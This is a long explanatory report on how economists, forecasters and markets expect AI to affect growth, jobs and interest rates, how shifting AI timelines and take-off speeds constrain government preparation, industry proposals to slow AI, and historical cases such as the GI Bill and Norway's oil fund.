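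If AI progress is rapid, economists expect unemployment to reach only 6%, since people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. They expect the labor share to fall to 45% by 2050, while AI experts expect 40%. Economists also expect median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. That is growth of 0.8% a year, while their growth forecasts imply that the economy would more than double. These forecasts come from separate questions, but together they suggest that most economists expect the gains from rapid progress to go largely to people who are already rich.

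Some measures have changed faster than economists forecast. Without assuming a particular scenario, the median economist expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61.0% at the start of 2030. By November 2026 it was 61.8%, half the forecast five-year decline in less than two years. Economists forecast a labor share of 54.3% in 2030, and the official figure is already 53.0%, though the two levels may not match exactly because the researchers built their series from an index. Neither decline is clearly due to AI.

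Medians also hide extreme forecasts. According to Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 took part as a superforecaster. Yet the superforecasters' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 4%, even under rapid progress.

Economists elsewhere also expect gains. In October 2026, the Financial Times surveyed 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, and 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. 冷眸 (2026), in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that the 54% is a share of economists, not a growth rate. It would be consistent with AI adding either half a percentage point or five percentage points to annual growth.

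### Are economists underreacting?

Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations and data centers take years to build. They also expected an aging population, trade wars and lower immigration to offset some of the gains.

Their forecast for 2030 is bolder than it looks because it is a five-year average. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth to average 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029. If growth is 2.5% in each of the first three years, it has to reach 4.5% in each of the last two to produce that average. The forecast seems to allow reasonably for slow adoption, since most companies still make little use of AI.

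The forecast for the late 2040s is harder to defend. By then, AI that outperforms the best people at most tasks would have existed for 15 years or more. Even if it took as long as electricity to affect the economy, most of that delay would be over. The forecast probably doesn't reflect an expected boom in the 2030s that fades by 2045. The researchers didn't ask about the years in between, but a boom would have left people richer, and the forecast of household income shows little sign of that.

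Another explanation, the researchers suggest, is that participants stuck too closely to the past because the survey website displayed a chart of historical data beside each question. It is also hard to take a scenario seriously for eight hours when you think it has a 14% chance of happening, so some people who gave a forecast "under rapid progress" may have been imagining something milder.

Economists who fully accept rapid progress in AI can still expect moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its abilities has already begun. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10% or 15%. Moll and Imas's baseline is well below that,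 but a treasury would still have to rewrite its budget forecasts to account for it.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Suppose two economists both think growth will be 8% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it doesn't. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, so their average forecasts are 4.4% and 2.6%. The gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 8% growth with it and the other 3%. Their average forecasts are then 3.5% and 2.25%, only because they disagree about how much rapid progress would affect the economy.

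Real forecasters disagree about both, and each is also unsure of their own answer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates these sources of uncertainty with a standard statistical method that splits the total variance of the forecasts (their squared spread) into percentage shares. It combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
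|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists therefore disagree far more about what capable AI would do than about how soon it will arrive. But at least for 2030, both disagreements are much smaller than each economist's own uncertainty.

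Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Those forecasts include one from Goldman Sachs in 2023 that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and one from the same year by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that it will add 2.8. The full range of forecasts is much wider, from 0.1% to 30% a year according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

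The forecasts conflict partly because they come from different groups of people. People who publish forecasts of 30% growth usually expect extremely capable AI, and few of them were among the 69 economists. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they measured the spread, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate it. Published forecasts also depend on both a view of AI and a view of the economy. Acemoglu based his low estimate on early chatbots, so we can't infer from it what he would expect from the AI in the rapid scenario.

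The scenarios also stop at 2030, so if two economists agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about how much it will improve by 2050, the method would count that as a disagreement about the economy. This could explain some of the 39.7% in the table.

Another reason, which seems to me the most important, is arithmetic. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress affects growth forecasts only if economists expect rapid progress to change growth a lot. The published shares imply that they expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If they had expected it to add 20 points, the same disagreement about its chances would have produced about 400 times as much variance, more than the entire spread the study measured. The finding that economists hardly disagree about AI therefore results partly from their belief that AI won't change growth much.

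Cunningham could still be right about the public argument, which includes people who expect that 20-point difference. Among economists, though, better AI alone may not resolve much of the disagreement. In February 2026, FRI asked a separate panel a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but expected growth of 3.0% by 2030 if it happened, compared with 3.3%. This shows that a group can think rapid AI progress is more likely without expecting more growth from it. The panels contain different people, so it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

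### What they want governments to do

The researchers also described six policies, each with a way to pay for it, and asked participants what each would do if the United States adopted it by the end of 2026. The four in the table would support people directly. Where the table gives a range, the forecast depended on whether participants assumed rapid progress.

| Policy | Effect on participation in 2030 | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
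|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.5 to +1 point | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of past pay for 18 months | none | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | −2 points | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | +1 to +2 points | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists expected none of these policies to raise annual growth by more than 0.2 percentage points. They thought the fifth policy, a federal program to speed up AI that would cost 0.4% of GDP a year, would add 0.2 or 0.3 points. They expected the sixth, a tax on the electricity AI uses, to have no effect on growth or participation.

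Economists were least willing to support the job guarantee, the policy they thought would do most to keep people in the workforce. They were much more willing to support better unemployment benefits, which they expected to change neither growth nor participation, and some valued the benefits for keeping society stable. Their preferences therefore depend on more than their forecasts of growth and participation. The public's preferences do too, since the public is four times as likely as economists to want a job guarantee despite making similar economic forecasts.

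How each policy was funded probably mattered too. The monthly payment came with a 15% sales tax, and many economists objected to the tax or to the effect on people's willingness to work. They might respond differently if a government funded the payment by taxing the owners of AI.

Participants said which policies they supported without assuming any particular scenario, so economists' support for retraining mostly applies to an economy that grows 2.5% a year. Several economists wrote that under rapid progress, machines might take over work faster than people could retrain. The 71.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to what economists would want in that case.

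### What interest rates might show

Surveys ask people what they think, while markets show what investors do with their money. If investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. A textbook formula gives the real rate as

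*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *ρ* measures impatience, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone who is getting richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% implies 31%.

An expected catastrophe also raises the rate, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made both arguments in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first circulated in 2023. They concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Halperin later worked on the Karger survey.

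*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a later study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the textbook theory, this means investors either lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. An AI enthusiast would predict neither change. But the study covers only a few releases, and other news also moved bond prices in those weeks.

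A modest chance of explosive growth would be hard to see in interest rates. Suppose investors think there is a 90% chance that the economy grows 2% a year over the next ten years and a 10% chance that it grows 30% a year. With *γ* equal to 1, the ten-year real rate is only about one percentage point higher than if they were certain of 2%. If growth is explosive, everyone will be so rich that a bond's payout is worth almost nothing to them, so raising the 30% to 300% would hardly change the interest rate. A 10% chance that nobody survives the decade would also add about one point.

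A bond trader who saw a one-in-ten chance of abundance would want about the same interest rate as one who saw a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by as much as either belief would. Companies that borrow to build data centers push rates up whether or not AI meets their expectations. Workers who fear losing their wages may save more, which pushes rates down.

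A direct bet on growth is easier to interpret. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which would imply a chance of about 20%. These odds mainly reflect the views of the people who made the bet, and they may understate the optimist's confidence, because an optimist who wins will probably collect in a much richer country, where the winnings matter less.

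### How well have these forecasters done on AI so far?

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked, unlike forecasts of economic growth in 2050. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

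The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides a more recent example. In April and May 2026, participants predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

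Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. He has argued since March 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge.

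Some people have overestimated AI progress, too. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, predicted that progress in detail. Two of its writers later checked their predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. Even so, their timetable was closer to events than many people expected when the scenario came out.

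Predicting how AI affects people's productivity at work has been harder. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers predicted 24%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

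AI skeptics often cited this result, but METR reported different results from a larger follow-up in February 2026. Programmers from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers now refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

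## How much do uncertain timelines and take-off speeds limit planning?

Forecasters have revised their dates for advanced AI faster than most parliaments can pass a law, which is a serious problem for any policy that has to start in a particular year. For many other policies, the date matters less than the time between the first clear sign of an upheaval and the harm it does.

### Dates that keep moving

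In a large 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When the organizers repeated the survey in 2023, the median was 2047, so the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. The median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains part of the change.

In their RAND report comparing these results, Sarma and colleagues describe a similar shift on the forecasting website Metaculus. In 2020, its median forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033, though Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of AGI than the surveys do. They also cite an older finding, based on a small set of predictions, that people tend to predict AGI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they make the prediction.

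The group behind the *AI 2027* scenario revises its dates every few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, said when it was published in 2025 that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median for an "intelligence explosion" from 2027 to 2028. His dates slipped to around 2030 by the end of that year before moving earlier again. The table shows his medians for two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that such a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

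| Date of forecast | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | | 2027 |

The first two rows come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An official who drafted a bill around the December figure would have thought she had nearly four years, but by August she would have had 15 months.

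Kokotajlo's co-authors use the same model and mostly the same evidence, but they get different dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Brendan Halstead's median for the automated coder was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The November revision followed a report by METR on research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's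 most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. The group's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

METR's evidence is more direct than a survey, but it covers one company, and some of it consists of employees' own estimates. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but programmers in METR's 2025 experiment had misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up. Lifland and his co-authors wrote quickly, warn that their modeling may contain errors, and want companies to pause. A model whose predictions were this far off after three months gave too narrow a range, which is a reason to widen the next forecast as well as shift it.

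When Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil both worked at Epoch AI, Barnett suggested to Erdil that forecasters who keep revising in the same direction could save time by moving all the way at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to tell whether he was biased. Extrapolating from past revisions is also risky, because anyone who had done so with Kokotajlo's in late 2025 would have moved in the wrong direction.

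### Fast abilities, slow economies

Erdil and Barnett represented the two extremes of opinion at Epoch in a conversation recorded in 2025. Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15. Barnett also expected that within 10 to 15 years AI would have the abilities needed for 30% growth, but his median estimate for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more. He was only 70% to 80% sure that such AI would produce growth that fast.

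The gap between his two dates comes mostly from arithmetic. If the abilities have a 75% chance of leading to 30% growth, then by the date when they have a 50% chance of existing, the growth has at most a 37.5% chance of having started. The chance of growth reaches 50% only when the chance of the abilities reaches two-thirds (0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5), or later if the economy needs time to respond. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore give economic dates ten years apart.

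Erdil expected slow growth because the abilities that impress people are rarely the ones employers pay for. Mathematicians earn a tiny fraction of national income, and mathematics is only one of many things research requires. Most jobs depend on abilities that nearly everyone has, such as changing a plan when something goes wrong or, in Barnett's example, assembling IKEA furniture. Evolution has refined these abilities over a long time, which may be why they are hard to reproduce in machines. Part of this argument is now outdated. Erdil pointed to an AI that spent 72 hours stuck in one part of a Pokémon game, but agents now often finish software tasks that take a person a day. However, AI has also produced major new results in mathematics and economic growth hasn't noticeably changed, which fits his argument.

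Sarma and colleagues list other factors that slow the spread of AI, including liability, regulation, public opposition and the cost of reorganizing a company. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. A company that can't yet tell which tasks are which has good reason to adopt AI slowly. People who expect rapid spread accept most of this about today's AI, but they think a much more capable system could learn a company's procedures on the job and solve its own adoption problems. Today's adoption figures can't show whether they are right.

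"Take-off speed" can describe how fast AI's abilities improve or how fast the economy grows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for abilities. He calls the take-off from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses it for economic output. In his slow take-off, the economy doubles over four years, growing 19% a year, before it first doubles in one year. A treasury official who hears that take-off will be "slow" should ask which definition the speaker means.

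AI abilities could advance rapidly inside companies before the economy shows any effect. Christiano and others who expect a gradual take-off reply that AI will speed up research slightly before it does so dramatically, which will give some warning. METR's report supports both sides. There were signs, and people were still directing the research when METR found them. But the models that gave Anthropic's staff the largest speed-up had not been released, and METR needed about 11 weeks with the company's internal data to measure the effect. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that, in METR's view, Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A government that watched only public models and productivity statistics would have learned of the acceleration months late.

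A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between AI that automates research and AI far beyond human ability. METR saw no significant bottleneck in its data, but those data cover only the early part of the process.

### How much warning is enough?

A policy arrives in time only if

warning > time to recognize the change + time to legislate + time to build + time to take effect

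"Build" here means hiring staff, writing software and finding the people who qualify. The next table uses invented but plausible numbers for a new program that supports people who lose their jobs. In the right-hand column, parliament has already passed the law and an agency is ready to run the program.

| Step | Starting from nothing | Law and agency ready |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the change | 12 months | 12 months |
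| Legislate | 12 months | 0 |
| Build | 18 months | 0 |
| Take effect | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 48 months | 18 months |

With ten years of warning before the upheaval, a government can start from nothing and still finish early. With three years, only a government that has prepared will finish in time. With one year, even a prepared government will be too late, and only a program that is already running will help. Preparation therefore determines whether a government finishes in time when the warning is between 18 months and four years.

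Planners can work without a date for the upheaval, and knowing how fast the change will be would help them more. A country that doesn't know whether the upheaval will come in 2030 or 2060, but knows it will have ten years of warning, can wait. A country that is certain of 2035 but will have only twelve months of warning needs its policies in force by 2034. The date still affects how long a government has to pay to keep a program ready, and whether the program is out of date by the time anyone uses it.

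Delays also matter more when growth is faster. Over three years, an economy growing 3.5% a year becomes 11% larger, while one growing 30% a year becomes 120% larger. If parliament sets a monthly payment at a fifth of current average income and the first payments go out three years later, the payment will be worth 18% of average income in the slower economy and 9% in the faster one, assuming the population hasn't changed. Linking the payment to average income would prevent this, but the total bill in the faster economy would more than double over the three years.

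The first step may be the easiest to shorten. National statistics can take a year to show a change clearly, but AI companies may know about it much sooner. Sarma and colleagues think only the companies can accurately measure how much AI is speeding up their own research, and that each has reasons not to publish the figure unless the others do. Earlier signals are also less reliable, so a government that acts on them will sometimes prepare for something that doesn't happen.

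### The messy middle

A slow change can fail to produce any response at all, even though it looks easier to plan for. The labor researcher Molly Kinder has described a "messy middle" in which AI takes over jobs gradually and things get worse for many workers without ever becoming a disaster. In a discussion with Patel and Trammell, Imas called this one of the worst scenarios because of its politics. A rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points becomes a national emergency if it happens quickly. If people gradually move into worse-paid work instead, as many telephone operators did, the unemployment rate barely changes.

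Suppose labor-force participation in the United States falls by three percentage points, or about eight million people. If that happens in six months, Congress will treat it as an emergency and pass legislation. If it takes ten years, participation falls 0.3 points a year, and economists can reasonably disagree each year about how much of the decline is due to retirement. A government facing a slow decline has plenty of warning but may never recognize the change.

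Imas pointed to COVID as evidence that governments can spend quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed about $2 trillion in relief within two weeks of the national emergency declaration. The law added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computers couldn't calculate a share of each person's former pay. The emergency sped up legislation, but states still had to deliver the aid through their existing systems.

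Patel wondered whether a faster take-off might be better for redistribution. He worried about an intermediate period in which AI had put people out of work but had not yet created enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought this possible only in a narrow range of cases, since technology that automates that many jobs should also make the economy grow very fast. The exception would be AI that costs only slightly less than the people it replaces. If a programmer costs $200,000 a year and AI does the work for $190,000, the employer saves $10,000, and even a tax that took the whole saving would replace very little of the lost salary. If AI does the work for $20,000, the saving is $180,000. AI prices have been falling quickly, so few jobs are likely to stay in the first situation for long.

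That answers the worry about whether there will be enough money, but it does much less to solve the political problem of deciding who should get it. Patel noted that a government won't know exactly who lost a job to AI, and that voters may not accept a $200,000 check to a former Meta employee when most workers earn far less. If people lose their jobs gradually, politicians also have no deadline for deciding.

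### Is it safer to prepare too early?

Many people who accept this uncertainty conclude that governments should plan for short timelines, because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the failures will be severe and easy to trace to a cause. If it comes in 2050, the government will have paid early for technical staff and monitoring that it could use anyway.

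Money spent preparing for a speculative danger, however, isn't available for a present one. Hasty regulation can also favor large companies that can afford lawyers over small ones that can't, and can block helpful uses of AI. These losses are hard to measure because nobody can count the products that people never tried to make. The argument for early preparation also sets no limit on spending, since a large enough possible catastrophe can justify any amount.

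They respond to this uncertainty by sorting policies according to how much each depends on the timeline. Some are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as having officials who can evaluate an AI system. But strict near-term safety rules make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it isn't. They also think different policies should respond to different kinds of evidence.

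| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system first shows a dangerous ability | It can do harm before anyone sells it |
| Research and infrastructure | Continuously | Stopping and restarting is costly |
| Jobs, benefits and education | When effects on the economy appear | Wages and job losses can be measured |

The third row seems to conflict with their own warning about waiting on retraining. They resolve this by saying that economic policy can follow observed effects only if the systems for responding already exist. For unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that move with a worker from job to job, those systems take years of legislative and administrative work to build. This is the difference between the two columns in the lead-time table. They also concede that if AI automates office work very quickly, retraining may not help even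 if it is ready, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

The report surveys other people's work and adds little new data. It was drafted largely by language models and checked by the researchers. It cites war games from 2024 in which participants' recommendations changed dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. That fits the idea that arguments over policy are often about how much time there is to prepare. The researchers acknowledge that if the leaders of AI companies who expect AGI within one to four years are right, much of the preparation the report recommends will come too late.

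### A break-even probability

An official who can't say how likely an upheaval is can still work out how likely it would have to be for preparation to pay. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit, say $1 billion. If the upheaval comes and the government isn't ready, the country loses 50 units that preparation would have saved. Half the time, though, the government would have had enough warning to respond without preparing, so preparation makes a difference only in the other half. If *p* is the probability of an upheaval, the expected benefit of preparing is

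*p* × 0.5 × 50 = 25*p*

This exceeds the cost of 1 when *p* is above 1/25, or 4%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% and someone who thinks it is 60% should both prepare, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

The answer changes a good deal with the inputs, all of which are guesses.

| What changes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Waiting would always be too late | 2% |
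| Waiting would be too late one time in ten | 20% |
| Preparation works only half the time | 8% |
| Preparation would save 5 units instead of 50 | 40% |
| Preparation also does 3 units of harm, such as blocking useful products | 16% |

The probability has to cover the period for which the preparation stays usable. For a standby benefit system that lasts ten years, the relevant figure is the probability over the whole decade, and a 4% chance over a decade is about 0.4% a year.

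Rapid progress in AI isn't the same event as an economic upheaval, so the 14% chance that economists gave to rapid progress by 2030 doesn't show that even skeptics should prepare, although it exceeds the 4%. Most of those economists expected a fairly mild effect on jobs. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and thinks it would cause an upheaval one time in four, puts the chance of an upheaval at 3.5%. Because that is below 4%, she could reasonably decline to pay for preparation.

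This kind of calculation also helps guard against the argument that catastrophe justifies any amount of spending, because it is applied to one policy at a time and requires the proposer to say what the policy would save and why it can't wait. Someone proposing a retraining scheme for jobs that may not exist couldn't say what it would save. The calculation doesn't prevent a proposer from exaggerating a figure, for example by entering 5,000 instead of 50.

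### Slowing AI down to gain time

The proposals so far take the speed of AI progress as given and try to make the government respond faster. In September 2026 Amodei instead called on the AI industry to slow down, which would give the government more warning. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

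On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. It said common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals.

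OpenAI wants to set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's own test data, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve in monitoring AI before they go past it.

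Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare, and perplexity misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step. The second problem is serious because models became far more useful in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mostly through reasoning and other training that perplexity doesn't capture. As the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between the two models. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that improvement.

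Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, and his company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three measures that Anthropic proposed in September: how much AI research is automated, how well people supervise AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, and safety work received 6% of research computing during one week in July. The 26% figure would be useful to an economic planner because it is a direct sign of a possible take-off.

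Neither company can make the others comply. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's text leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. A company that stayed out of the agreement would gain from everyone else's caution.

For an economic planner, the value of a slowdown depends on how long it lasts. A six-week delay makes little difference to a government that needs four years. If companies halved the pace of progress, an upheaval that would have given one year of warning might give two, which is enough for the prepared government in the lead-time table but far too little for the unprepared one. This assumes that new AI abilities set the pace of economic change. Most companies have barely started to use the AI they can already buy,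 and none of these proposals would stop them from replacing staff with it.

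## Have policies prepared before an economic upheaval stayed useful?

A policy prepared early helps only if it still fits when the upheaval arrives. During the Second World War, the United States passed laws partly to prepare for a postwar slump that never came. Norway passed a law creating an oil fund six years before it had money to deposit. The US Congress wrote a pension formula in 1972 that it had to replace five years later. It also set up a program for workers displaced by imports, but the program failed to reach most of them when imports surged.

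### The slump that never came

In 1943 Paul Samuelson, then a young economist working for the Roosevelt administration, warned of "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced". The warning appeared in his chapter of *Postwar Economic Problems*, edited by Harris (1943). The longer passage quoted by Econlib shows that his prediction depended on the war ending within six months and the government then rushing to demobilize, lift price controls and cut its deficit.

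The war lasted two more years, but the government then did much of what he had feared. Government spending fell from 48% of output in the first half of 1945 to 22% in early 1946, and the armed forces shrank from 12.2 million people to 5.2 million. *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period* (Sapir, 1949) gives these figures and compares a representative government forecast from 1945 with what happened. Sapir had helped to produce a similar forecast.

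| Millions of people, first quarter of 1946 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Labor force, including the armed forces | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Civilians with jobs | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Unemployed (what remains) | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Forecasters calculated unemployment by subtracting one large number from another, so modest errors in those numbers produced a large error in the result. Their forecast of output was about 12% too low, partly because they assumed that prices would stay level, and their forecast of unemployment was three times the actual figure. Sapir pointed out that a margin of $10 billion either way on output, or about 6%, could produce a range of five or six million in the employment estimate. A government would want quite different policies at the two ends of that range.

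He thought it was worse that economists had got the direction wrong, predicting weak demand and falling prices when the country got inflation. One economist in Washington who expected prosperity later recalled that the head of a war agency had filed his memorandum with a note that it was too absurd to read. The reasons for the smooth transition are still disputed, and an essay from the Independent Institute calls the usual explanations extremely problematic.

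Congress had passed the GI Bill in June 1944, partly because it feared this slump and partly because many members remembered the jobless veterans who had camped in Washington in 1932. The law gave unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to a year. It also paid for college or vocational training and guaranteed loans for homes, farms and businesses.

Veterans drew less than a fifth of the money set aside for the weekly payment, which would have mattered most if the forecast had been right. Nearly eight million of them used the education and training benefits. *The 'Social Warfare State'* (2019) credits the bill with a 20% rise in higher educational attainment and notes that Congress has kept renewing and expanding it for later veterans.

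The education benefits may also have helped prevent unemployment. According to a 2006 book review in the Los Angeles Times, studying for engineering degrees kept veterans from flooding the labor market in the late 1940s. That is plausible for 1947, when more than a million veterans were in college. But fewer than 100,000 had enrolled by the fall of 1945, so college can't explain why unemployment was so low that winter.

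The GI Bill did not benefit all veterans equally. Vanderbilt University's *Democracy's proving ground* (2012) describes large benefits for many white men and far more modest ones for other veterans. A textbook, *Social welfare policy*, attributes this partly to the state and local officials who ran much of the program. The economists Sarah Turner and John Bound found in 2003 that the bill substantially raised the education of black veterans who were likely to have access to colleges outside the South, but did little for those limited to segregated southern colleges.

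The Employment Act of 1946 came from the same fear, but Congress changed it heavily before passing it. The original bill, introduced in January 1945, would have required the president to forecast each year how far total spending would fall short of the amount needed for full employment, and to propose federal spending to close the gap. Based on the forecasts in the table, he would have had to propose a large stimulus for 1946, when consumer prices rose 18%.

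Congress removed that requirement. The final act committed the government to promoting "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power" and created the Council of Economic Advisers, an annual economic report and a congressional committee to study the report. All three still exist. Because they only advise, it is hard to show that they have lowered unemployment, but a wrong forecast could not make them obsolete.

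### Norway's oil fund

Norway found a large oil field in 1969. According to Fortune's *Norway's trillion dollar oil problem* (2014), economists advised officials in the early 1970s to save the profits in case the price fell. Politicians spent the money and ran up debts, recovered, and then spent and borrowed again before the price collapsed in 1986.

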